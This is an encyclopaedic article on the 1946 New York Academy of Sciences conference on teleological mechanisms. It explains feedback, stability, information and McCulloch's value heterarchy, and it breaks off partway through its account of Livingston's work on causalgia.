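# The 1946 New York Academy of Sciences conference on teleological mechanisms

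## What was the 1946 conference, and why was it held?

On 21 and 22 October 1946, the New York Academy of Sciences held a conference on "teleological mechanisms". Teleology means explaining a thing or an action by the end (in Greek, *telos*) it serves, for example explaining the heart by the body's need to move blood. A teleological mechanism, as the speakers used the term, is a system that pursues an end through feedback, with no cause acting on it from the future. They had in mind thermostats and gun-aiming machines, nerves and muscles, the chemistry of lakes, and possibly whole societies.

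The social scientist Lawrence K. Frank arranged the conference. He drew the main speakers from a private group that had begun meeting in New York in March 1946 to discuss what was later called cybernetics. The Academy published their papers in its *Annals* in October 1948.

### Purpose and the future

Most scientists of the 1940s distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends or purposes. Aristotle had counted a thing's end among its causes (the "final cause"), so that the grown oak helps to explain the acorn. Physics had managed without ends since the seventeenth century. The objection to them is that an end comes after the thing it is supposed to cause. If a man stretches out his arm because he will shortly be holding a glass, the cause comes after its effect, and if he knocks the glass over instead, the supposed cause never happens. Biologists who used purpose in their explanations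 risked being accused of vitalism, the belief that a special life force steers the organism. Behaviourist psychologists avoided the problem by recording only stimulus and response.

In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the closing paper of the conference, McCulloch and Pitts held that Aristotle had never meant that the future acts on the present. "The future does not operate to alter the present," they wrote. On their reading, the kind of bird an egg will become is the end of the processes inside it, but only the energies already in the egg do any work. They also credited Thomas Aquinas with unintentionally helping physics by separating the divine end from the natural push from behind, which left good Christians free to study the push. The conference needed a system that had an end but contained only pushes from behind.

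A thermostat is an example of a teleological mechanism. Suppose someone sets the dial to 20 degrees in a room that is at 18. The device contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. At 18 degrees the strip closes an electrical contact and the furnace runs. As the air warms, the strip bends the other way, and slightly above 20 degrees the contact opens and the furnace stops. The room then loses heat through its walls until the strip closes the contact again.

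Every cause in this sequence comes before its effect. The furnace is controlled by the present temperature and the position of the contact, which someone set earlier by turning the dial. The future temperature of 20 degrees has no effect on it. It is still reasonable to say that the furnace runs in order to bring the room to 20 degrees, because it runs longer if someone opens a window and less if thirty people come in. The means change with circumstances while the result stays roughly the same, which is much of what people mean when they call behaviour purposeful.

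Feedback is the return of part of a system's output, or of information about it, to its input. Here the output is heat, and the strip returns information about the heat to the switch. The feedback is negative because it opposes deviations, warming the room when it is too cold and letting it cool when it is too warm. In papers of the 1940s it is also called inverse feedback. If the contact were wired backwards, the furnace would run harder as the room got hotter. The furnace heats the air, the air bends the strip and the strip switches the furnace, so together they form a circular causal system, one in which each part affects the others and is affected by them in turn. The physiologist Walter Cannon had described similar regulation in the body, which keeps its temperature and many other internal conditions steady, and had named it homeostasis.

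"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", published in the journal *Philosophy of Science* in January 1943, extended the idea of regulation to purpose. Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist and Cannon's chief collaborator, wrote it with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Their thesis, as McCulloch and Pitts reported it, was that negative feedback controls purposeful behaviour. For example, a torpedo can steer by the noise of a ship's engines. When the ship turns, the noise arrives from a new direction, and the rudder moves until the torpedo points at the source again. The correction is driven by the error, which is the difference between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the noise. In his summary of the discussions that followed the war, McCulloch extended the description to animals, saying that an animal pursuing a target adjusts its behaviour to the outcome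 of what it has just done, to reduce the error.

A single working thermostat is enough to establish that a physical system can pursue an end without any influence from the future. No thermostat can establish the stronger claim that purpose in animals and people consists of negative feedback. The example even points to a difficulty with that claim, since a person chose the 20-degree setting.

### Three meetings in one autumn

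Rosenblueth had presented the idea in May 1942, before it was published, to about twenty scientists at a New York meeting of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a charity with an interest in medical research. They included the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, and several wanted to continue the discussion. The war delayed this, partly because Wiener's related work on aiming anti-aircraft guns was secret.

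The foundation began a regular series of conferences, the Macy meetings, in March 1946. There were ten by 1953, all but one of them in New York City, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics “Thought Collective”*. Frank Fremont-Smith of the foundation organised them and McCulloch chaired them. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* lists a core group of 21 at the start, including Wiener, Rosenblueth, Bigelow, Bateson, Mead, Frank, the mathematician John von Neumann, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson and Walter Pitts, a young logician who worked with McCulloch. Outsiders came only by invitation.

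In *The Colloquy of Living Things*, an address from the early 1960s, McCulloch recalled that the organisers chose two members from each field so that every speaker would have at least one listener who understood his shop talk. He also recalled that the first five meetings were "unpublishable", with members leaving in tears. He was entertaining an audience and probably exaggerated, but the foundation did publish proceedings only from the sixth meeting onwards. In 1946, therefore, a scientist outside the group could not attend uninvited or read about the meetings afterwards.

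Two additional meetings that autumn brought other people into the discussion. Their titles are similar to each other and to that of the Macy meeting held between them, and later accounts sometimes treat them as a single meeting.

The earliest of the three took place in September. At the March meeting, Wiener and von Neumann had told the group that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, though no economist or political scientist attended any of the ten conferences. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed a separate meeting to introduce social theorists to the new ideas, and Bateson organised it under the title "Teleological Mechanisms in Society". According to the American Society for Cybernetics, the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton and the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn attended and could question Wiener and von Neumann directly. Parsons and Merton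 never attended a main Macy meeting. The September group asked the core group to clarify two terms from psychology, "field" and "Gestalt" (a whole that is perceived directly, not assembled from parts).

The second Macy meeting, held in October under the title "Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems", took up that request but made little headway. The psychologist Kurt Lewin set out his own version of field theory at length. The members found they disagreed about what the words meant, and they postponed the matter until the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler could come. T. C. Schneirla, who studied animal behaviour, spoke about how army ants communicate by touch and chemical signals. The guests included W. K. Livingston, whose subject was pain.

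Frank's conference at the Academy followed directly. It was titled "Teleological Mechanisms" and was not part of the numbered Macy series or Bateson's project.

The dates of the Macy meetings are less certain than those of the Academy conference. The American Society for Cybernetics dates the first to 8 and 9 March 1946, while an encyclopaedia article, *Macy conferences*, gives 21 and 22 March. The archive that holds McCulloch's file on that meeting, *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946), gives only the year. One reason to prefer the society's date is that it compiled its chronology largely from the published histories. For the second meeting, the society gives only the month, and the encyclopaedia article gives 17 and 18 October, a Thursday and Friday, which fits with the Academy conference opening the following Monday. Bateson's meeting is the worst documented. KubeDojo's *The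 Cybernetics Movement*, an online chapter that is not very authoritative, dates it to 20 September but also calls it the second Macy meeting.

### The speakers and the audience

In *Technocratic Optimism, H. T. Odum, and the Partial Transformation of Ecological Metaphor*, the historian of ecology Taylor (1988) lists Frank's introduction, followed by Wiener, Hutchinson and finally McCulloch. He omits Livingston, but the American Society for Cybernetics names Livingston as one of Frank's four featured speakers, and in the printed discussion an audience member referred to biological systems that Livingston had discussed. Livingston's paper comes between Hutchinson's and McCulloch's in the *Annals*, and he may well have spoken in that position, though the printed order doesn't prove it. Wiener's subject was time and the nervous system, Hutchinson's was ecology, and Livingston's was a form of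 chronic pain. McCulloch drew the theory together at the end.

The conference included at least two more papers. McCulloch and Pitts mentioned that speakers had given examples from ecology, cultural anthropology and public opinion, and a footnote describes the papers on the last two as unpublished without naming their authors. Neither Taylor's list of speakers nor the society's includes anyone who fits. The Macy group had obvious candidates, since Bateson and Mead were anthropologists and Lazarsfeld studied public opinion. But belonging to the group does not show that any of them spoke at the conference, so it remains unclear who wrote the papers.

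That uncertainty applies to Bateson in particular. He organised the September meeting, and earlier in 1946 he had argued for better theory in the study of society in a short piece in *Science* on physical thinking and social problems, which Hutchinson followed with one on social engineering. After the October Macy meeting he wrote to McCulloch, worried that so much attention to Köhler would draw the group into a quarrel within psychology. He was clearly active around the time of the Academy conference, but none of this shows that he spoke there. An account that credits him with giving a paper at the conference, or with organising it, has probably confused it with the September meeting.

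Who came to listen? Taylor calls the conference "in effect, a Macy conference 'open house'", but he supplies neither an attendance figure nor the terms on which the Academy admitted people. The best evidence for his phrase is the discussion printed after McCulloch's paper, which has three contributors:

- F. H. Pike of Columbia University, a physiologist who had published on breathing since before the First World War
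- Donald Herr of the Control Instrument Company in Brooklyn, who worked on servomechanisms (feedback devices whose target value someone can set from outside the loop)
- L. A. MacColl of Bell Telephone Laboratories, author of a 1945 textbook on the theory of servomechanisms

None of the three appears among the members or guests of the 1946 Macy meetings. Two worked in industry as engineers or in similar jobs, and they answered McCulloch with practical points about how designers keep feedback devices stable. So the conference reached people outside the invited circle who knew feedback from their own work. But three people, all from New York institutions, are a small sample. Frank most wanted social scientists to attend, and these three names don't show whether any did.

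The printed discussion may also differ from what people said aloud. Pike's contribution comes with eight references and reads like a prepared text. Herr, however, disputed a remark by McCulloch that stability is the quality an organism desires, "if only to avoid the opposite". The remark is missing from McCulloch's printed paper. Herr presumably heard it at the conference, which would mean the printed paper is not a transcript.

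### What Frank hoped for

Frank had been a go-between from the beginning. At the first Macy meeting, he suggested that the group's ideas needed a more general language than any one discipline's. The Academy conference let him try the ideas on a wider public. McCulloch and Pitts similarly described one of its aims as extending the range of subjects to which the ideas apply.

In passages of the foreword that Taylor quotes, Frank told his audience that they were living through "one of the major transitions or upheavals in the history of ideas". He thought the social sciences had the most to gain, and expected that they would "probably make amazing advances" once they accepted the newer conceptions and learned to think in terms of circular causal processes. According to Taylor, Frank also hoped to get rid of two older positions, vitalism and the kind of determinism in which causes run in a straight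 line to their effects.

Taylor connects this confidence with the war. Many of the Macy scientists had spent the war working on urgent problems, with ample money, colleagues from other fields and public esteem, and they carried their confidence into peacetime. That experience explains the tone better than any result Frank could point to, because the social applications were still proposals in October 1946. McCulloch was more guarded about them when he closed the conference. He too hoped for a society with enough negative feedback to prevent another world catastrophe, but he said it would take years of data to tell whether negative feedback accounts for the stability of groups.

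### The papers in print

The Academy published the proceedings on 13 October 1948 as article 4 of volume 50 of the *Annals*. Library records list the whole issue, pages 187 to 278, under the organiser's name, as Frank (1948), *Teleological mechanisms*.

| Author | Paper | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence K. Frank | Foreword | 189–196 |
| Norbert Wiener | Time, Communication, and the Nervous System | 197–219 |
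| G. Evelyn Hutchinson | Circular Causal Systems in Ecology | 221–246 |
| W. K. Livingston | The Vicious Circle in Causalgia | 247–258 |
| Warren McCulloch (a reprint adds Walter Pitts) | A Recapitulation of the Theory, with a Forecast of Several Extensions | 259–277 |

The delay of almost two years put the conference papers at a disadvantage, because Wiener's book *Cybernetics* also came out in 1948 and gave readers a fuller treatment by the best known of the speakers. The issue still reached print before any proceedings of the Macy meetings. Historians have mostly overlooked it and concentrated on the main series. Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), the first large history of the Macy meetings, focused on the psychologists, psychiatrists, anthropologists and sociologists who attended them.

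The reprint of the closing paper names McCulloch and Pitts as its authors, but Taylor cites only McCulloch, and the text supports Taylor's attribution. It is in the first person singular, and the writer recalls a puzzle he ran into "more than 20 years ago in experimental esthetics", when Pitts, born in 1923, was a small child. The writer also credits "Walter Pitts" by name with some mathematics about networks of nerve cells. Herr and MacColl, replying in the discussion, spoke only of McCulloch. Pitts evidently supplied some of the mathematics, which may be why an editor later added his name.

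## How did Wiener and McCulloch explain purpose?

McCulloch closed the conference by splitting the problem of purpose into two questions: what gives a machine a goal at all, and what determines which goal it has. According to McCulloch and Pitts, the conference had answered both. In their view, a machine has a goal because activity runs round closed circuits, and that goal can be anything the machine can compute from the differences it can detect.

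Different parts of a thermostat explain why it has a goal and what that goal is. It has a goal because the furnace, the air and the metal strip form a circuit. The goal is a temperature because the strip bends in response to temperature rather than humidity. Replacing the strip with a hair, which lengthens in moist air, and the furnace with a humidifier would produce a similar circuit that held humidity steady.

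McCulloch traced the closed circuit back to the governor that James Watt built for a steam engine in 1784. By 1850, French physiologists had defined the reflex as activity that starts with a change in some part of the body, travels to the central nervous system and returns to the same part, where it reduces, stops or reverses the change. McCulloch said this "is exactly what the governor on a steam engine does."

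### Gain and stability

McCulloch described every loop by its closed path, its natural period and its gain. The natural period is the time a signal takes to go round once. The gain is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop compared with its size at the start. (The *Annals* text has this ratio upside down. It must be a slip, because the paper goes on to say that disturbances grow when the gain is above one, and in his later summary of the Macy meetings McCulloch defined gain as the ratio of output to input.)

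His rule was that feedback regulates only if it opposes the change and has a gain below one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose something is 10 units from its target, and each trip around the loop reverses the deviation and multiplies it by the gain.

| Gain | At the start | After one trip | After two trips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | The deviation dies away |
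| 1 | 10 | −10 | 10 | It swings at a constant size |
| 1.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | It grows |

The loop opposes the deviation in all three cases, but at a gain of 1.2 each correction overshoots the target by more than the original error. The swings then grow until the system breaks or until they are large enough that the gain has fallen to one. McCulloch thought that any negative feedback loop could become unstable in this way. It can happen when the gain rises, the natural period changes, or the loop has to work at a frequency it was not built for. McCulloch explained clonus, a rhythmic jerking of a muscle, as a failure of this kind in the stretch reflex, which occurs when the reflex's gain rises or the signals that normally inhibit it fail.

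McCulloch's rule is too strict. In the discussion printed after the paper, MacColl said that stability depends on gain and phase shift together. The phase shift is how far a regular swing falls behind in one trip round the loop, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. If the trip delays the signal by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, the delay cancels the reversal that makes the feedback negative, and the signal increases the deviation. MacColl's condition was that the phase shift must not be near 180 degrees at any frequency where the gain is near one.

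The loop in the table violates this condition when its gain is one. Its deviation changes sign on every trip, so a full swing takes two trips and each trip delays the signal by half a cycle. McCulloch's limit is correct for loops like this one, whose gain is the same for fast and slow swings. In many physical loops, though, inertia reduces the gain as the swings get faster. Such a loop might have a gain of 9 for slow disturbances but only 0.5 at the frequency where the phase shift reaches 180 degrees. It would be stable even though it exceeds McCulloch's limit.

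The correction matters because a regulator with a gain below one does not regulate well. Suppose that cold weather would leave a room 10 degrees below its target without regulation. The regulator's correction is the gain *g* times the remaining deviation *x*, so *x* = 10 − *gx*, which gives *x* = 10/(1 + *g*). A gain of 0.5 leaves the room 6.7 degrees too cold, while a gain of 9 leaves it one degree too cold. A loop with a gain below one, as McCulloch's rule requires, would remove less than half of a lasting disturbance like this one.

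McCulloch knew that gain varies with frequency. His rule is correct if "gain" means the gain at the frequency where the returning signal adds to the deviation, but he did not state that restriction. In his later summary, he said that a loop can oppose disturbances at some frequencies and reinforce them at others, yet he wrote that all loops become reinforcing when the gain exceeds one.

Herr objected to treating stability as the aim. In his experience with servomechanisms, settings that made a device very stable also made it slow and inaccurate, while settings that made it fast and accurate brought it close to instability, so engineers chose a compromise to suit the job. Herr thought the same was true of organisms, which need stability in some surroundings and accuracy in others. He also pointed out that an organism might survive a period of instability and reach a new stable condition.

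Lowering the gain is therefore only one remedy for instability, and often a poor one. MacColl warned that it could make a system too sluggish to be worth having, and compared it to giving a patient depressive drugs, which presumably raise the thresholds of parts of the nervous system. Engineers usually preferred to change how the gain and phase shift vary with frequency. They did this by altering the inertias, stiffnesses or resistances in the device, or by adding smaller loops, as Wiener had suggested for steering a ship.

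MacColl's biological example was a person learning to skate. Beginners hold much of the body rigid, notice a fall late and then overcorrect. With practice they notice sooner and make many small, quick corrections. They become more stable while moving faster and more freely. Weakening their responses would not be enough to achieve this. MacColl inferred that the number of feedback loops in the skater's nerves and muscles increases greatly, though he had no measurements.

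All these calculations assume a linear loop, in which the effect of combined causes is the sum of their separate effects. McCulloch said that most circuits in the body are linear only for small disturbances, and that otherwise he looked for a change of variable, such as a logarithm, that would make the mathematics simple again. Wiener later became more doubtful about this approach. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that the simple linear feedbacks of the early work had turned out to be "far less simple and far less linear" than they first seemed. He compared attempts to stretch the linear theory to the last stages of Ptolemy's astronomy, when astronomers kept adding epicycles.

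### Kinds of loop

McCulloch divided negative feedback devices into homeostatic devices, servomechanisms, and a third class he called appetitive. Homeostatic devices hold internal conditions steady. In an appetitive device, the feedback loop passes through the world outside the system, as when an animal pursues food.

He admitted that the distinctions were "a bit arbitrary". A device's class depends partly on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. A household thermostat, for example, is homeostatic if the system is the whole house, and it is a servo device because someone can turn the dial. If the system is only the box on the wall, the thermostat is appetitive, because the loop runs through the air of the room.

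It is harder to tell whether a bodily process contains a particular loop at all. Pike raised this question about breathing. Some physiologists believed that the brain's breathing centre was automatic, sending out its rhythm without needing incoming signals. Pike argued that breathing could count as a feedback mechanism only if it probably depended on signals returning from the respiratory muscles, and he thought it did. As evidence, he reported unpublished experiments in which alligators died promptly after he cut the sensory roots of their chest nerves and left the vagus nerve untouched.

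Pike was right to ask for evidence of a return path, since a regular rhythm alone does not prove that one exists. But the alligator results are weak evidence, because cutting those roots removes many sensations besides those from the breathing muscles. His condition is also too narrow for breathing as a whole. By his own account, a rise in carbon dioxide in the fluid around the breathing centre increases breathing. Faster breathing removes carbon dioxide, so the blood provides a negative feedback loop even if the muscles return no signals.

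### Wiener on messages

McCulloch held that a feedback loop carries information, and that the energy in it doesn't matter. A thermostat's metal strip, for example, sends a signal to the switch but supplies none of the room's heat. Wiener's conference paper, "Time, Communication, and the Nervous System", offered a way to measure the information in such a signal.

Ernst von Glasersfeld came across Wiener's paper in 1963 while setting up a computational linguistics project. He quotes its central claim in *Wiener's Insight into Communication* (1994): "The message, to convey information, must represent a choice from among possible messages." Wiener's example was the ready-made Christmas or birthday telegram. The telegraph company had a hundred numbered, elaborate greetings and sent only the number of the one the customer picked. Wiener said the information in the telegram depends on the choice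 among the hundred greetings, not on the length of the text.

The usual measure of information is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possible messages, in units called bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Six such answers can pick out one greeting from 64, and seven can pick out one from 128. A choice among 100 equally likely greetings carries log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, regardless of the greeting's length. Using a logarithm lets the information in separate messages be added. Two telegrams allow 10,000 combinations, and log₂(10,000) is about 13.3, twice the figure for one. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) also starts from a message selected from a set, and credits the engineer Ralph Hartley with choosing the logarithm.

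The figure of 6.6 bits assumes the greetings are equally popular. If half of all customers chose greeting number 1 and the rest were spread evenly over the other 99, the average telegram would carry only about 4.3 bits, because the recipient could often guess the message. In *Information et entropie*, Triclot identifies the use of probabilities as the main advance Wiener and Shannon made in 1948 over earlier measures. He also treats their definitions as equivalent, with Shannon starting from sequences of symbols and Wiener from continuously varying signals.

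Wiener's statistical approach grew out of his wartime work on aiming guns, as Fano noted in a March 1949 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An anti-aircraft gun has to fire at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. The predictor uses only the aircraft's past positions and the statistical relation between earlier and later ones, although the gun's behaviour looks as if it were controlled by the future. McCulloch credited Wiener with showing that there is a best possible prediction from such data, and how to obtain it.

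*Information Processing*, an article on cognitive psychology, quotes another of Wiener's examples, which shows the connection with purpose most clearly. Someone picking up a pencil decides to pick it up, not to contract particular muscles, and the hand moves so that the remaining distance keeps shrinking. Wiener argued that for this to happen, the nervous system must continually receive information, through the eyes or the sense of position in the limbs, about how far the action still falls short.

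The amount of information fed back to a loop limits how finely it can correct itself, but the loop has a purpose only if that information is about what the loop controls. Weaver (1949) warned that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry equal information in the technical sense. Likewise, a thermostat wired to a strip in the flat next door would receive as many bits as one wired to a strip in its own room, but it would fail to control its own room.

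### What a nervous system can detect

McCulloch held that a machine's goal depends on what it can detect and compute, so the question of an animal's goal became one about its nerve cells. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts had treated the firing of a nerve cell as an event that either happens or does not, like a statement that is either true or false.

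At the conference, McCulloch illustrated this with a cell C that receives signals from two sources, A and B. A may fire alone, B may fire alone, both may fire, or neither may. If neither fires, nothing excites C, so it stays silent. In each of the other three cases, C may fire or stay silent depending on the wiring, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. For example, C might fire only when A and B fire together, or only when A fires without B. If a steady background of excitation allows C to fire even when both sources are silent, there are 16 possible rules, one for each logical function of two inputs.

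McCulloch said that such a network could compute any computable number if it had memory and enough cells. According to *Genealogies of organizational closure*, however, the networks can compute only what a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes on a tape, can compute with a finite tape. McCulloch partly allowed for this by noting that an organism can make lasting marks and read them later, so it is not restricted to the memory inside its head.

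An animal with this kind of computing power still cannot respond to everything around it. The eye has more than a hundred million receptors, each signalling or silent at a given moment, so it can be in 2 to the power of 100,000,000 states. McCulloch put the number of cells in the brain at only about ten billion, far too few to have one for each state. The retina therefore picks out coincidences and abrupt changes and sends this summary to the brain along about a million fibres from each eye. As a result, an animal can pursue only ends it can define from the summary.

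McCulloch thought an animal gets its target partly by inheritance and partly by learning, whereas a person sets a thermostat's. He supposed that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together. An animal with a new problem behaves more or less at random until something works. Success then ends the activity, and the connections last in use remain in place, much as the small magnets in a lump of iron keep their position after the external field disappears. He called this another example of inverse feedback, but he could see no way to prove it. His account also leaves the target's origin partly unexplained, because something must already count as success before the animal can learn from it.

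### Conflicts between ends

An organism has many loops, and they can require opposite actions. McCulloch's example was swallowing and inhaling, which would kill the animal if they happened together. He concluded that the loops must be connected so that one can inhibit the other. Pike disagreed because he regarded swallowing and breathing as separate responses to separate stimuli, and he suspected that physiologists used "inhibition" as a name for a process they did not understand. He said a mechanical account should use mechanical terms. That is a fair demand, but McCulloch did offer a mechanism, in which an impulse from one cell prevents another from firing.

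McCulloch went further and argued that an animal's values have no common measure. If they had one, a rat equally inclined towards food and sex should accept the same amount of punishment to get either. He said that rats take far more punishment for sex than for food. When hungry enough, almost all rats choose food over sex, sex over avoiding pain, and avoiding pain over food. He concluded that values "differ in kind, not merely in degree".

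McCulloch printed no data for this. He did not say how many rats there were, how the experimenters punished them or who did the work. He had made the same argument in 1945, in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, where he wrote that a single circular preference would rule out a common scale. That paper mentions such cases in aesthetics, economics and the study of conditioned reflexes, but it also gives no data.

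The logic works if the preferences are truly circular. On a common scale, food would have to score higher than sex, sex higher than avoiding pain, and avoiding pain higher than food, so food would have to score higher than itself. But the rat tests, as McCulloch described them, do not establish a circle. A rat that accepts a shock to reach a mate is choosing sex with a shock over having neither. A rat that gives up food because of a shock is choosing neither over food with a shock. One scale can accommodate all of this:

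| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Food | 5 |
| Sex | 4 |
| Sex with a shock | 3 |
| Neither, and no shock | 2 |
| Food with a shock | 1 |

These invented scores reproduce every choice McCulloch reported. They only require that a shock spoils eating more than it spoils mating, which is quite possible. He needed to assume that the shock subtracts the same amount from both to get a contradiction.

Another difficulty is that McCulloch described groups of rats, and a group's preferences can be circular even if no single rat's are. For example, a third of the rats might rank food first, then sex, then avoiding pain; another third might rank sex first, then avoiding pain, then food; and the remaining third might rank avoiding pain first, then food, then sex. Two thirds of the group would then prefer food to sex, two thirds sex to avoiding pain, and two thirds avoiding pain to food. If all three majorities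 were larger than two thirds, some individual rats would have to have circular preferences, but McCulloch gave no proportions for two of the three comparisons.

Even a real circle of preferences would support less than he claimed. It would show that no single set of fixed scores explains the animal's choices, but the animal could still compare food with sex, since it does so whenever it chooses between them.

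McCulloch's argument about the nervous system is stronger. In the 1945 paper he drew a network of six neurons forming three loops, each of which inhibits one of the others, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. He called this arrangement a heterarchy, in contrast to a hierarchy. According to Arbib in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values*, McCulloch's point was that nothing in the structure of nerves requires a strict ranking of actions. The network proves that a simple mechanism can have circular preferences, but it doesn't prove that rats or people have them.

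McCulloch later told the Macy group that if chance determined the organisation of such a network, its preferences would be circular half the time. The simplest calculation gives one in four, because each of the three pairs can go either way and only two of the eight resulting arrangements are circular. The group also wondered whether the pecking order of chickens contains such circles, but McCulloch said nobody had enough data to tell.

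## How was feedback applied to ecology, pain and society?

Nobody could take apart a lake, an injured nerve or a nation to trace its feedback loop, as an engineer can with a thermostat. To show that two things form a loop, an investigator has to show that each affects the other, and also has to find out whether the returning effect opposes the original change and how strong it is. Hutchinson measured the movement of chemicals through nature but only modelled the regulation of populations. Livingston's clinical evidence on pain fitted a loop, but the loops in society were only proposals.

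### Carbon and phosphorus

In Taylor's summary, Hutchinson opened "Circular Causal Systems in Ecology" by claiming that groups of organisms persist within circular causal paths that are "self-correcting within limits". If a disturbance exceeds the limits, violent oscillations drive part of the system to extinction, and a new system without that part replaces the old one. Hutchinson inferred that natural systems must have ways of damping their oscillations, or they would not have lasted.

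The inference is plausible, but persistence alone is poor evidence of feedback. A population may have survived because little has disturbed it, or because migrants keep replacing its losses. Hutchinson needed to find feedback loops, and he looked for them in two ways.

The first was to draw up budgets, one for carbon in the whole biosphere and others for phosphorus in lakes. A budget lists how much of an element each part of the system holds and how much passes between the parts each year. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky had already tried to estimate such flows for the whole Earth. According to *Cycles and circulation*, a history of the idea of cycles in biology, Hutchinson drew on Vernadsky to extend his studies of a local lake to a global model. He was also impatient with ecologists who called a community of species a kind of organism but only classified it. In a 1940 review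 he remarked that if a community is an organism, it should be possible to study its metabolism.

The budgets were the most firmly quantitative part of his paper, but a balanced budget doesn't show that anything is regulating the balance. Suppose a bath holds 100 litres, with 10 litres a minute running in and 10 draining out, and someone tips in another 20 litres. If the drain still passes 10 litres a minute, the bath stays at 120 litres. If the deeper water pushes 12 litres a minute through the drain, the level falls back towards 100. Only the second case involves negative feedback, although the budget before the disturbance was the same in both.

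To tell them apart, one has to know how the flows change when the amounts change. Hutchinson suggested mechanisms of this kind. For example, if the air contains too much carbon dioxide, more of it dissolves in the ocean. He also related the growth of living things to the concentration of available nutrients. He had measured or estimated the amounts and had reasons to expect feedback, but he could not tell from the budgets how strongly it acted.

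### Populations that respond late

Hutchinson's second approach was to write equations for population growth. Taylor describes this half of the paper as speculative, with little reference to observations. It ended with a graph in which scientific knowledge grew faster than exponentially.

The equation that mathematicians now call Hutchinson's, or the delayed logistic equation, is:

dN/dt = rN(t)[1 − N(t−T)/K]

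Here *N(t)* is the size of the population at time *t*, and *dN/dt* is its rate of change. *r* is the growth rate per head without crowding, *K* is the number of animals the surroundings can support, and *T* is the delay before crowding affects growth.

If *T* is zero, this is the ordinary logistic equation. Suppose that *r* is 0.5 per day and *K* is 1,000. A population of 500 then grows by 0.5 × 500 × (1 − 0.5) = 125 animals a day. Growth slows as the population approaches 1,000 and stops there. A population above 1,000 shrinks. This is negative feedback, and *K* corresponds to the thermostat's setting.

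Hutchinson added the delay because animals can't adjust their numbers at once. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* carry their eggs in a brood pouch, so the young hatching today come from eggs formed earlier, perhaps in less crowded water. If there are 1,000 animals now but there were only 500 at time *t* − *T*, the equation gives growth of 250 a day even though the population is already at its limit, so the population overshoots before the correction comes.

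Whether the swings die away depends on *r* multiplied by *T*, which follows from the stability conditions MacColl gave in the conference discussion. A population adds up its growth over time, so a regular swing in numbers runs a quarter of a cycle behind the swing in the growth rate. The delay increases this lag. If a swing takes four times the delay to complete, the delay adds another quarter of a cycle, making the total lag half a cycle, or 180 degrees, and the feedback reinforces the swing. For small swings of that period, the gain is 2*rT*/π, which reaches one when *rT* is π/2, or about 1.571.

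With *r* at 0.5 per day, the critical delay is therefore about 3.14 days. Solving the equation for delays on either side of it gives these results:

| Delay | *rT* | Gain | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 | 0.64 | Small swings die away, each about a fifth the size of the one before |
| 4 days | 2 | 1.27 | The swings never stop, and the peaks are about 40 times the troughs |
| 5 days | 2.5 | 1.59 | The swings never stop, and the troughs are about a thousandth of *K* |

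*Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae* points out that the troughs deepen very quickly once *rT* passes the threshold. If *K* were 500 and the delay five days, the population would fall to less than one animal. A real population would probably die out, which fits Hutchinson's claim that violent oscillations cause extinctions. In the equation, though, half an animal can recover and multiply, so the extinction has to come from something outside it, such as the fact that animals come in whole numbers.

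Hutchinson proposed the equation in 1948 and pointed out that a delay could cause oscillations. The usual statement that it oscillates above π/2 also relies on later mathematics. In 1955 the mathematician E. M. Wright proved that for *rT* above π/2 some solutions keep oscillating without settling. The calculation of gain above covers only small disturbances, but Wright conjectured that below the threshold a population would settle after a disturbance of any size. By 2014 other mathematicians had proved this for values of *rT* up to 1.5706, about 0.0002 short of π/2. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) covered the remaining values.

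According to *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019), the ecologist Robert May later fitted the equation to the swings in A. J. Nicholson's laboratory populations of blowflies. The fit shows that a delay could explain the swings, but the evidence would be more convincing if someone had measured *r* and *T* separately and then predicted the swings from them.

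The equation's form is also open to doubt. It applies the delay to deaths as well as births, so past crowding can keep a population shrinking even when there is now plenty of room. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) notes that Hutchinson did not model the food supply explicitly. Food is part of the feedback loop, since the animals eat it and its scarcity then slows the population's growth, but the equation replaces it with the fixed number *K*. In *Time Lag in Population Models* (1957), Wangersky and Cunningham took up the problem of delays at Yale, Hutchinson's university. They complained that early models of population growth described situations far from those in nature.

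### Causalgia

In "The Vicious Circle in Causalgia," Livingston described a harmful feedback loop. Causalgia is a severe burning pain that can follow an injury that damages a nerve without severing it. A light touch or a jolt can set it off, so patients guard the affected hand even from their doctors.

Livingston, a surgeon, collected information on more than 1,200 wounds from high-velocity missiles during the Second World War, according to Spillane (1999) in *Reviews of Educational Material*. The accepted theory at the time was that pain travels along a fixed pathway from the skin to the brain, in proportion to the stimulus. Some of Livingston's observations did not fit this theory. For example, when he blocked a nerve with a local anaesthetic, the relief sometimes lasted far longer than the drug, and was possibly permanent. Under the accepted theory, the pain should have returned as the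 drug wore off.

Livingston proposed that the injury had started self-sustaining activity in the spinal cord, among the short nerve cells that connect incoming fibres to outgoing ones. Once impulses were circulating there, an ordinary touch could trigger an abnormal volley that the brain interpreted as pain.

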